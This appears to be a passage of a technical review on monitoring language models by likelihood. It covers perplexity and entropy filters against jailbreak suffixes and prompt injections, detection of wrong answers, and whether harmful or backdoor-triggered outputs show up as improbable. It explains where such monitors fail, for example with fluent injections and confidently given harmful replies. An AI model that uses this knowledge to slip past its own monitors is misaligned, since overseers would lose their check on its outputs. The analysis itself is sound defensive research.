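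The filter scored only the retrieved email. The researchers set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% on harmless emails. They also tested self-reflection, in which Gemini receives a description of prompt injections and has to answer whether the material contains one. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro were:

| Defence | Unreadable injections detected | Readable injections detected (two methods) | False positives |
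|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 68.75% | 0% and 0% | 1% |
| Self-reflection | 100% | 100% and 98.7% | 2% |

The perplexity filter detected 75% of the unreadable injections aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, and again missed the readable ones. Only a method that considered the injections' meaning detected the readable ones. Self-reflection's detection rate, however, ranged from 23% to 82% in one set of experiments, depending on how the prompt described an injection.

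A windowed version of the perplexity filter worked better on the unreadable injections. With a 20-token window, it detected 81% of them with no false positives and 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These figures seem to come from very few injections, since 68.75% is 11 out of 16, and 81% and 90.5% match 17 and 19 out of 21. The difference between 69% and 90% is therefore uncertain, but the complete failure on readable injections is expected from how the score works.

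Shi and colleagues also tried the perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0, with injections in calendar entries. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which they consider high, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Looking for a change partway through

When a hostile suffix follows an ordinary request, a monitor can check for a change within the prompt instead of scoring the prompt as a whole. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do this with next-token entropy, which they observed often stays higher throughout an optimised suffix, even if the prompt's overall perplexity is unremarkable.

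The detector gets its baseline from the system prompt, which is the same for every user. It computes the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens and the median distance from that median, then multiplies the distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Using medians keeps a few very uncertain positions from distorting the baseline. The detector then measures how many of these scaled distances the entropy of each token in the user's message lies above or below the median, and adds the results in a CUSUM, the running sum that cannot fall below zero.

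Suppose the median entropy is 1.2 nats and the deviation is 0.74 nats. If the entropies in a suffix average 1.57 nats, they are on average half a deviation above the median. Thirty such tokens raise the sum by about 15, even though no single token looks odd. The prompt's score is the highest value the sum reaches.

The main test used 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. The attacks came from five methods, and each attack consisted of a forbidden request and a machine-generated suffix. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual collection of questions and half from a collection of general instructions. The researchers chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity of attacks from three methods designed to produce fluent text.

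On LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46. The best windowed perplexity reached 0.77, and the changepoint detector reached 0.88.

The matching forces the first figure to be near 0.5. If the attacks and the harmless prompts both have perplexities of 20, 50 and 90, the attack scores higher in three of the nine pairs, lower in three and equal in three. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The benchmark's figure differs slightly because its attacks also include two methods excluded from the matching. Across the six models tested, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.51.

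The 0.46 therefore doesn't show how well perplexity would work on an operator's own traffic. The benchmark tests whether anything other than perplexity separates attacks from harmless prompts with similar perplexity. This also puts windowed perplexity at a disadvantage, because prompts with high overall perplexity tend to contain high-perplexity windows.

Another measure, F1, combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. The changepoint detector had an F1 of 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity. Whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.67, which is what flagging every prompt would score on a test set that is half attacks. The changepoint detector had the highest F1 on all six models, although its lead on Vicuna-7B was only 0.001. On that model, windowed perplexity had the higher AUROC, 0.85 against 0.82.

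### Accumulation and length

To find out where the improvement came from, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested surprisal and entropy on LLaMA-2-7B, each with a CUSUM and with the highest value at any single token. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | Highest single token | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.783 | 0.918 |
| Entropy | 0.706 | 0.878 |

Switching to a CUSUM raised the AUROC by 0.135 for surprisal and 0.172 for entropy, while switching from entropy to surprisal raised it by at most 0.077. The method of accumulating the signal therefore mattered more than the choice of signal, as one would expect if fluent suffixes cause a drift rather than a burst. Surprisal worked better than entropy with both methods, but the researchers kept entropy for the rest of the work because they could base its normal level on the system prompt.

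Excess surprisal, which is surprisal minus entropy, might work less well here because the suffixes tended to raise both. The researchers did not test it.

Prompt length may explain some of the CUSUM's advantage. The paper compares prompts matched on perplexity, but it does not describe matching them on length. An attack contains a request and a suffix, so it may often be longer than a harmless question. A running sum has more chances to reach a high value in a longer prompt. The paper's main setting makes an effect of length more likely because it has no slack, the small amount that a CUSUM usually subtracts at each token.

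Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they added half a deviation at every token instead of subtracting anything, F1 improved on all six models, by 0.08 on Vicuna-7B. With that setting, longer messages get higher scores even when their entropy is normal. Comparing the detector with one based on length alone would show how much of the result comes from entropy.

The same caution applies to the detector's ability to locate a suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which the alarm first went off inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. The detector's alarm never went off before the suffix. Locating the suffix would help an operator who wants to remove it and keep the request. But an accumulating score tends to cross its threshold late, and the suffix always came last in this benchmark, so the result may partly reflect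 the suffix's position.

The changepoint detector lost its advantage over windowed perplexity when the researchers set the threshold without examples from the attack method they were testing. Its average F1 was then 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best window. These scores are much lower partly because each test compared a single attack method with all the harmless prompts, so false alarms reduced F1 more. The comparison also favoured windowed perplexity somewhat, because the researchers picked its best window size after seeing each test's results. Still, on this evidence, an operator who expects new kinds of attack has little reason to prefer the changepoint detector.

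Neither method is accurate enough to be the only basis for refusing a request. In a separate test with 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts of similar perplexity, the changepoint detector found 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. Windowed perplexity found 82% and flagged 37%. When the researchers chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks and reset the thresholds, the changepoint detector flagged 18% of the harmless prompts and windowed perplexity flagged 99%.

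### Saving calls to a guard model

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried the changepoint detector as a first stage before two versions of Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier. Llama Guard took about half a second to check a prompt on a data-centre processor, while the detector adds very little computation.

The test stream contained 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks. The harmless prompts were again unusually improbable. The system sent Llama Guard only the prompts that scored above a threshold and treated the rest as harmless.

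At the threshold with the highest F1, the detector avoided 22.3% of calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 16.7% of calls to the second. A higher threshold saved more while keeping the same F1 to two decimal places:

| First stage | Calls saved, Llama Guard 1 | Calls saved, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changepoint detector | 42.2% | 33.8% |
| Best windowed perplexity | 18.2% | 13.5% |
| Whole-prompt perplexity | 0.0% | 0.2% |

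These savings came with more missed attacks. With the first Llama Guard, the detection rate fell from 85% to 82%, so the system missed roughly 20 more of the 724 attacks. F1 did not fall because the first stage also kept some harmless prompts from reaching Llama Guard, which would have wrongly flagged them.

A perfect first stage would have avoided nearly 96% of the calls to Llama Guard. The entropy score sent 58% of the prompts to the first Llama Guard and 66% to the second, whereas the trained first-stage classifiers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind send about 10% and 8% of traffic to the next stage. Those systems handle different traffic, and the harmless prompts in this test were deliberately difficult, so the entropy score could avoid more calls on ordinary traffic. But an operator who already has a good trained first stage would probably gain little by replacing it with an entropy score.

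### A filter that never went off

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Granite 4.1. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records it was tested on, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks.

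The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds, so each prompt counts 30 times. The 346 successes are a total over the five thresholds, an average of about 69 per threshold across 600 prompt-model pairs. Granite 4.1 accounts for 260 of the 346, and two of the six models had no successful jailbreaks in this part of the audit.

The filter also differs from the one Alon and Kamfonas tested. Pratap and colleagues describe it as a "token-ratio detector" with a ten-token window and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. These are almost certainly not limits on perplexity itself, because ordinary messages often have a perplexity above 10, and a limit of 2 would flag almost everything. The filter may instead compare one part of a prompt with another, in which case the absence of a flag would mean that no short stretch stood out from the rest. The paper doesn't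 name the scoring model, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that the attacks had perplexities at or below those of harmless prompts, and that no threshold could work. This may well be true of fluent jailbreaks, but the audit reports no perplexity values and includes no harmless prompts for calibrating a threshold.

Other results in the audit are hard to reconcile with a filter that never triggered, since such a filter should leave the models' behaviour unchanged. With the filter, the success rate fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4. The paper also reports that a token-ratio heuristic filtered 803 records without any signal above the threshold. That heuristic might explain the fall on Phi-4, and random variation between runs might explain the rise on Gemma 4, but the paper doesn't confirm either explanation.

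The audit is therefore weak evidence that the detection rate is exactly zero. But its result is consistent with the results on Gemini, where a filter with a properly calibrated threshold missed readable injections, and with Alon and Kamfonas's own warning about jailbreaks written by hand.

### Who gets the false alarms

A likelihood filter flags improbable text, so its false alarms affect people whose harmless messages get a low probability from the scoring model. Shi and colleagues name code, web addresses and mathematics as likely causes of false alarms, and warn that one threshold may not suit every topic. Long, repetitive code can be very predictable, but a short extract with unusual variable names may not be.

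The filter can also flag people who make typing errors, because a misspelt word often breaks into several rare tokens. Suppose a 15-token message contains four spelling mistakes and each adds 7 nats of surprisal. The mean surprisal per token rises by 1.9 nats, which multiplies the perplexity by about 6.5. Someone with dyslexia, or someone writing in a second language, could then trigger the filter repeatedly with ordinary questions.

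Prompts in other languages can score higher or lower. A model that has seen little of a language predicts it badly, but its tokeniser may also split each word into many pieces, and the later pieces can be easy to predict. In the test with 724 attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out Swahili and Finnish questions to avoid extreme effects of this splitting, so their false-positive rates of 18% to 29% don't cover those languages. They recommend checking false-positive rates separately for each language and subject area, and recalibrating regularly.

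An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of harmless messages are English prose with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and the other 10% have a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, but the smaller group accounts for 55% of the false alarms, and each of its messages is eleven times as likely to trigger one.

A better scoring model could reduce some of these differences, because a model that has learned more code or Finnish predicts it better. It would also make such messages easier to tell apart from gibberish. The models in the tests by Jain and colleagues and by Alshaalan and Rodrigues had at most 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so current models might produce fewer false alarms of this kind.

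Encoded data is harder to deal with because its entropy is high under any model. Base64, a common way to write a file as text, uses 64 characters. When the file is compressed or encrypted, these characters look random, and each carries 4.16 nats. If a token covers two characters on average, the text has a perplexity of about 64², or 4,096. Nearly 90% of the optimised strings in Alon and Kamfonas's measurements exceeded 1,000, but a filter with that threshold would also flag an encoded image that a programmer pasted in.

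An operator could recognise common encodings with ordinary software and leave those stretches out of the score, although another check would then have to cover them. Separate thresholds for each language or type of content would also help. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate needs about 1,000 harmless messages from each group, by Hyndman and Frazier's rule of thumb, and these may be hard to collect for rare languages. For groups with too little data, the operator could send flagged messages to a classifier such as Llama Guard. A harmless user would then wait only about half a second longer, as long as the classifier works in their language.

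## Does a low-likelihood answer tend to be a wrong one?

An operator can score replies as well as prompts, to try to catch wrong answers before a user relies on them. The hypothesis is that a model puts most of its probability on one answer when it has learned the relevant fact and spreads it over several when it has not. Its answers would then tend to have higher surprisal when it has not learned the fact.

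On short factual questions, wrong answers tend to have a lower likelihood than right ones, but the separation is moderate. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, tested six open models on three sets of questions and found an average AUROC of 0.72. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal variance, a monitor with that AUROC would catch about a third of the wrong answers at a false-positive rate of 10%, and about 7% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

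A correct answer can have a low likelihood for two reasons. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so long answers have low likelihoods even when they are right. The same answer can also be phrased in many ways, and each phrasing gets only part of the answer's total probability.

### One answer in five phrasings

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model can answer Canberra in five phrasings, each with a probability of 0.16, or Sydney in one phrasing with a probability of 0.20. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.80, but the most probable single string is the wrong answer.

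Suppose also that each Canberra phrasing has four tokens. The Sydney answer could be two tokens long or, if the model wraps it in a sentence, eight. In nats:

| Score | One Canberra phrasing | Sydney, two tokens | Sydney, eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 1.83 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Mean surprisal per token | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Surprisal of the meaning | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The total slightly favors the wrong answer. The mean ranks the answers correctly only if the wrong answer is short, so it depends on wording that has nothing to do with geography. Only the last row, which adds the probabilities of all phrasings with the same meaning before taking the logarithm, ranks the answers correctly whether the wrong answer is short or long.

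A monitor usually sees one answer per question and compares it with answers to other questions, so the number of ways to phrase an answer can distort the comparison. Suppose a model gives Canberra as its answer with a probability of 0.80. If it has only one way to phrase that answer, the surprisal is 0.22 nats. If five phrasings share the probability equally, each has a surprisal of 1.83 nats and might trigger an alarm, even though the model is just as likely to answer Canberra.

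### Entropy over meanings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a score called semantic entropy to deal with phrasing. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities within each group. It then computes the entropy over the meanings $c$:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

For the question about Australia, the entropy over the six strings is 1.79 nats, while the entropy over the two meanings is 0.50.

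Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model, to test each pair. Checked against 300 of their own labels, it was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, whose questions are about a given passage. On both sets, semantic entropy was a better predictor than ordinary entropy of whether an answer was correct.

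Their printed formula for estimating semantic entropy from a sample is flawed because it averages the surprisals of the meanings found and counts each meaning once, so a rare meaning weighs as much as a common one. In the Canberra and Sydney example, it gives 0.92 nats instead of 0.50. Aichberger and colleagues instead average over the sampled answers, which weights each meaning by how often it appears.

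Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied the method to confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. A model that confabulates is likely to give a different answer when sampled again, which raises the entropy over meanings. They also used a discrete version that ignores token probabilities and counts how many samples fall into each group. If eight of ten samples say Canberra and two say Sydney, the discrete semantic entropy is again 0.50 nats. This version works even if the provider keeps token probabilities private, but it is no longer a likelihood score.

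### The case for a single answer

Sampling ten answers to every question takes far more compute than scoring the one the user receives. Aichberger and colleagues argue that scoring one answer is enough, as long as it is the model's most probable one.

Their argument starts from how one penalises a prediction. If the penalty for a sampled answer is its surprisal, the expected penalty is the entropy, which depends on every possible answer. They use a simpler penalty, which is 0 if the sampled answer is the model's most probable string $y^*$ and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then

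$$1 - P(y^* \mid x),$$

so the only probability that matters is that of $y^*$. Finding this string exactly is infeasible, so they use the answer from greedy search and score it by its total surprisal. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this as a very efficient estimate that works well in practice. For long outputs, greedy search may even be preferable to the exact maximum, which in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation systems was often an empty string.

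The argument justifies using one string but does not solve the phrasing problem. For the question about Australia, the expected penalty is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 over strings but would be 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 over meanings. Aichberger and colleagues discuss the version over meanings but leave it for future work because it would again require several samples.

They tested the idea on TriviaQA, SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google). The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each as a base model and as an assistant. The models answered either in a short phrase or in a full sentence. For short answers, the researchers judged correctness in two ways, by word overlap with a reference answer and by asking a large Llama model. Semantic entropy used ten samples per question. Averaging the published AUROCs over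 models and datasets gives:

| Score | Short answers, word overlap | Short answers, model as judge | Full sentences, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Greedy answer, total surprisal | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Greedy answer, mean surprisal | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The greedy answer's total surprisal had the highest overall average, 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.690 for the original version. The differences between datasets were larger. On short answers that a model judged, the original semantic entropy averaged 0.70 on TriviaQA, 0.75 on SVAMP and 0.65 on NQ-Open, while the greedy answer's surprisal averaged 0.72, 0.76 and 0.68. Discrete semantic entropy did slightly better than the greedy answer on SVAMP and NQ-Open. The greedy answer's overall lead is too small to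 settle which score is more accurate, but drawing ten samples gave little or no benefit in these tests.

The last column, for full-sentence answers, matters more for a monitor because chatbots mostly write sentences. There, the AUROCs of all four scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above guessing. Only a small share of the tokens in a sentence carry the fact, and the choice of wording around them adds surprisal too. The greedy score also did worst on the largest assistant model, with an AUROC of 0.56 for full sentences, and that model is probably the closest of the six to a commercial chatbot.

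Deployed systems often sample their replies instead of decoding greedily. On TriviaQA, the surprisal of a single sampled answer was a clearly worse predictor of correctness than the surprisal of the greedy answer. To get the better predictor, an operator whose system samples would have to generate a second, greedy answer, which might differ from the one the user saw.

### When the marking scheme prefers short answers

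Every AUROC for detecting wrong answers depends on the method used to label answers as wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the choice of method can change which uncertainty score performs best.

Random marking errors do limited damage. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the score, the formula in the paper simplifies to

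$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but their order stays the same.

The order can change if the marking and the score share a bias. ROUGE-L, a common marking method, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference, in the same order. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" gets 1.0, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gets only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the sentence is marked wrong. It also tends to have a higher total surprisal than the single word, so when a likelihood score flags it, the evaluation counts a correct answer as a detected error.

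The effect can be large. Suppose half of a model's answers are single words and half are sentences, and that half of each kind are right. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the marking scheme rejects every sentence, only the right single-word answers pass. Two thirds of the rejected answers are sentences, so length alone has a measured AUROC of 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They compared eight scores under seven marking methods, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Answer length alone was competitive with proper scores under marking by word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when another language model did the marking. The ranks of sequence probability and perplexity shifted dramatically between marking methods. The researchers suggest that length bias inflated the rank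 of sequence probability in LM-Polygraph, an earlier benchmark of such scores.

The researchers had four people judge each of 450 answers to find out which marking method to trust. Marking by a language model agreed best with these judgements, which supports the rankings that put length last. However, the researchers warn that if the same model marks the answers and produces the scores, its marking errors may be correlated with the scores.

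Length bias may account for some of the greedy score's lead over discrete semantic entropy, but probably not all of it. The lead was about 0.02 under word overlap and about 0.01 when a model judged the same short answers. However, the judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same family and size as two of the six models tested. The comparison also lacks a baseline score based on length alone, which would help explain why total surprisal beat mean surprisal by 0.07 on full sentences. Aichberger and colleagues think that averaging dilutes the effect of the few improbable tokens that reveal a doubtful fact, but longer sentences may also have contained more mistakes.

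### Predicting errors from the question

An operator could also check the likelihood of the question before the model answers. If the model assigns the wording a low probability, it may have seen little similar text in training and may be more likely to answer wrongly.

*Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combined this idea with a consistency check. The method rewords a question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. In one example, ChatGPT had to work out a restaurant's weekly income from its bookings. It answered $240 when the restaurant belonged to Tom and $108 when it belonged to Kanan; the right answer is $180. The method then adds the question's total and mean surprisal.

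The researchers reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged answers that are wrong as the threshold falls. Flagging at random gives a value close to the error rate. Averaged over six datasets of factual, arithmetic and common-sense questions, the results on a 100-point scale were:

| Score | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.7 | 47.3 |
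| Perplexity of the answer | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Surprisal of the question | 48.3 | 51.6 |
| Disagreement between answers | 51.7 | 54.5 |
| Disagreement and question surprisal | 58.1 | 60.4 |

On average, the question's surprisal predicted errors at least as well as the answer's perplexity, though both did only a little better than chance. Surprisal was more useful when combined with the disagreement score, where it improved error prediction by about six points on each model. On Llama 2, however, adding it made no real difference for one set of factual questions and slightly worsened prediction for the other. Surprisal may also predict errors partly because it reflects question length, since a question's total surprisal grows with every token and longer arithmetic problems often have more steps to get wrong.

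Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, studied errors where the wording itself is the difficulty. They gave models a sentence and asked whether an expression in it was literal or figurative, for example whether "Washington" meant the city or the US government. They trained small classifiers to predict the model's mistakes from token probabilities in that sentence.

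Averaging log-probability over the sentence was not sensitive enough for the larger models. On Qwen2.5-14B, classifiers using only this mean caught no errors on four of the five datasets (an F1 of 0), and oddballness did no better. Adding entropy and measures of how much each token helps predict the next raised F1 to between 6 and 34 on those datasets. Also giving the classifier the location of the tricky expression raised it to between 12 and 40. This fits the earlier finding that averaging over a long sequence hides a short burst of unlikely tokens, but an operator rarely knows which part of a user's message to check.

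The high scores in the same study are less impressive than they seem. On the fifth dataset, every simple score reached an F1 of exactly 87.8 for Qwen2.5-14B. The classifiers probably flagged every answer, which would produce that figure if 78% of the answers were wrong. F1 also depends on the chosen threshold, so a value of 0 does not prove that the probabilities contained no information. The classifiers also needed labelled mistakes to learn from, while a plain likelihood threshold does not.

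### Answers after long reasoning

The models in the tests of greedy likelihood and semantic entropy mostly gave short answers. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought $z$ before its answer $a$, so an operator has to choose which part to score.

When a score combines the reasoning and the answer, ordinary variation in the reasoning's surprisal is much larger than the effect of a doubtful answer. With the token statistics from the earlier examples, the surprisal of 10,000 tokens of reasoning has a standard deviation of 120 nats, while a doubtful answer might add two or three. Scoring only the answer doesn't help if the reasoning has already stated it. After "so they make $240 a week", the answer "$240" has almost no surprisal, whether or not the arithmetic was right.

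What the operator would want is the probability of the answer over all the ways of reaching it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

Running the model several times and counting how often each final answer appears estimates the probability of an answer directly, which is what discrete semantic entropy does. This takes a lot of compute because each sample is a complete chain of reasoning, and ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true probability of an answer is 0.7, its share among ten samples has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

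Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, may weaken the signal further. Suppose three answers to a question have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right on the available evidence. Ordinary language-model training minimises average surprisal, which is lowest when the model gives each answer with those same probabilities. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is highest when the model always gives the first answer. That answer would then have zero surprisal but would be wrong 60% of the time. Real training may not go that far, and it may include a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

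Aichberger and colleagues found that, on full-sentence answers, the greedy score's AUROC averaged 0.64 for the three base models and 0.60 for the three assistants. Assistant training may explain the difference, but it can combine several methods, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2023 that scores based on a model's confidence in its own output would become less effective as developers trained models further.

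### Errors the model is sure of

A model that has learned something false, or misread the question, can assign a high probability to every token of a wrong answer, so sequence likelihood will not flag the error. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly notes that explanations can be invalid even when the model's entropy is low. Aichberger and colleagues also acknowledge that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer, particularly when the training data were consistent but inaccurate.

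Sampling more answers does not help detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia with a probability of 0.97, the answer has a surprisal of 0.03 nats and the semantic entropy is about 0.13 nats. Both figures would be the same if the model gave Canberra with that probability. This is why Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, where the model's answer changes from one sample to the next.

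The share of confident errors limits how well any likelihood-based score can detect wrong answers. Suppose 30% of a model's wrong answers have the same distribution of scores as its right ones. Even if the monitor separated all the other errors perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it would miss nearly 30% of all errors. To catch the confident errors, an operator needs evidence from outside the model's probabilities, such as a reference work that contradicts the answer.

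## Does harmful or rare behaviour show up in the likelihood of the output?

When a model scores its own replies, anything it does routinely has low surprisal, including harmful behaviour and errors it makes with confidence. If training has left a customer-service model with a habit of flattering users or inventing refund policies, replies that do so will not stand out, because the score measures how far a reply departs from the model's usual behaviour.

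### Rare across traffic, likely given the prompt

Suppose that one request in a million contains a certain prompt, and that the model gives a harmful reply to it with probability 0.99. If $x$ is the prompt and $E$ is the harmful reply in any wording, their joint surprisal splits into two parts:

$$-\ln P(x, E) = -\ln P(x) - \ln P(E \mid x) = 13.82 + 0.01 \text{ nats}$$

Across all traffic, this harmful reply occurs about once in a million requests, but the model gives it 99% of the time when it receives the relevant prompt. Given that prompt, the choice to reply harmfully adds only 0.01 nats to the output's negative log-likelihood, whereas a refusal would add 4.6 nats. A monitor that scores outputs given their inputs is therefore more likely to flag a refusal than a harmful reply.

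An operator could try to capture the other 13.8 nats by scoring replies without their prompts, using a model fitted to ordinary replies. But every reply about a subject that makes up a millionth of traffic, such as a rare beetle or a village bus timetable, has the same 13.8 nats. If such subjects together account for a tenth of requests, a threshold low enough to catch the harmful reply would also flag the replies to all of those requests.

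Behaviour that depends on a trigger follows the same pattern. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until its input indicates that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Given that input, the bad behaviour is the likely output. A gibberish trigger might make the input itself look unusually unlikely, but a date is ordinary text and probably would not.

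To build the benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed small language models random inputs, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters, and always took the most likely next token. They then selected target tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each target is rare across inputs, but whenever it appears, it has the lowest surprisal of any token at that position, so no surprisal threshold could single it out.

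Rewording a request can turn a rare behaviour into a likely one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how likely open models are to answer harmful requests. They also had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without any attempt at a jailbreak. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the original and the most harmful rewording compare as follows:

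| Model | Probability of harm, original | Probability of harm, reworded | Surprisal of the behaviour (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 | 13.9, then 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 | 15.9, then 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 8.5, then 0.8 |

Rewording the question changed the surprisal of the behaviour by up to 14.6 nats while the harm stayed the same, so a threshold on surprisal would mostly respond to how the user phrased the question. These rewordings are the worst of 25, and the smallest estimates are too low for the researchers to have checked by direct sampling.

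### Unlucky samples

A harmful reply can also be a rare sample from a model that nearly always refuses. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models, took one greedy reply to each, and then sampled 10,000 more. Another language model judged which replies were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
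| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy column, where the model always picks its most likely next token, the smallest Llama model gave harmful replies to one request in six. Scoring those replies with the same model would give each token the lowest surprisal possible at that step. Most of the harm in the last column comes from replies that one or two samples would miss.

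The judge may have wrongly marked some of those samples as harmful. If it did so for one refusal in 10,000, then after 10,000 samples per request, 63% of requests to a model that always refused would have at least one reply marked harmful. The 17.9% for Olmo implies that the judge's average error rate on Olmo's refusals is at most about one in 50,000, but it could make more mistakes on other models' replies.

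If a model produces a harmful reply once in a million samples, that rarity accounts for 13.8 nats of the reply's surprisal. This would again be hard to see in a 1,000-token total, and would stand out only if it were concentrated in a single token. Even then, with the exponential tail from the earlier example, about 0.6% of ordinary 1,000-token replies would contain a token at least as surprising.

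At ten million replies a day, the monitor would raise about 56,000 false alarms daily. If each reply had a one-in-a-million chance of turning harmful, there would be only about ten real cases a day. Checking only the first five tokens, where a model often starts either to refuse or to comply, would cut the false alarms to about 280 a day but miss any reply that turned harmful later.

Many services also drop very improbable tokens before sampling, which would prevent the output from turning to rare behaviour at a single token with a one-in-a-million probability (13.8 nats). But the same rarity can build up over several tokens. Four choices with a probability of about 3% each multiply to about one in a million, and each adds only 3.5 nats.

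### Loops and corrupted text

A repetition loop lowers surprisal, because after a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the next repetition is nearly certain. If every token in a 500-token loop has a probability of 0.99, the loop adds 5 nats, whereas 500 ordinary tokens would add 250. The reply's total is then 6.4 standard deviations too low if the operator knows its expected log-loss, but only 1.2 if the expected log-loss varies between topics as in the earlier example. Subtracting entropy does not help, because entropy falls along with surprisal, leaving an excess of only −23 nats for the whole loop.

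Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, found loops like this while looking for hard-to-read text. They studied an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and measured difficulty by the length of words and sentences. In about four million ordinary samples, difficulty stayed within the range of the training stories. They then used a sampler that, like Karan and Du's, rewrites text from a random point, but theirs favours difficult text instead of probable text.

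In one of the resulting stories, a character's name turns into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times. Most difficult texts were somewhat less probable than easy ones, but the model gave these loops a high probability, even though they are rare and no person would write them. The evidence comes from a tiny model and mainly from one prompt, but it agrees with the earlier finding that people gave the worst ratings to very predictable text. Dorman and colleagues suggest counting immediate repeats of a token as an early warning that takes little compute, which tests for loops more directly than likelihood does.

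Corrupted text raises surprisal if the corruption comes from outside the sampling process. If a software fault replaced 20 tokens of a reply with random ones from a vocabulary of 50,000, those tokens would add at least 216 nats on average. Checking surprisal over a short window would detect them as easily as it detected the first machine-generated attack suffixes. But if the model itself drifts into nonsense, excess surprisal stays normal, as it did for the ungrammatical samples that Mudireddy and colleagues generated.

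### Scoring with an earlier model

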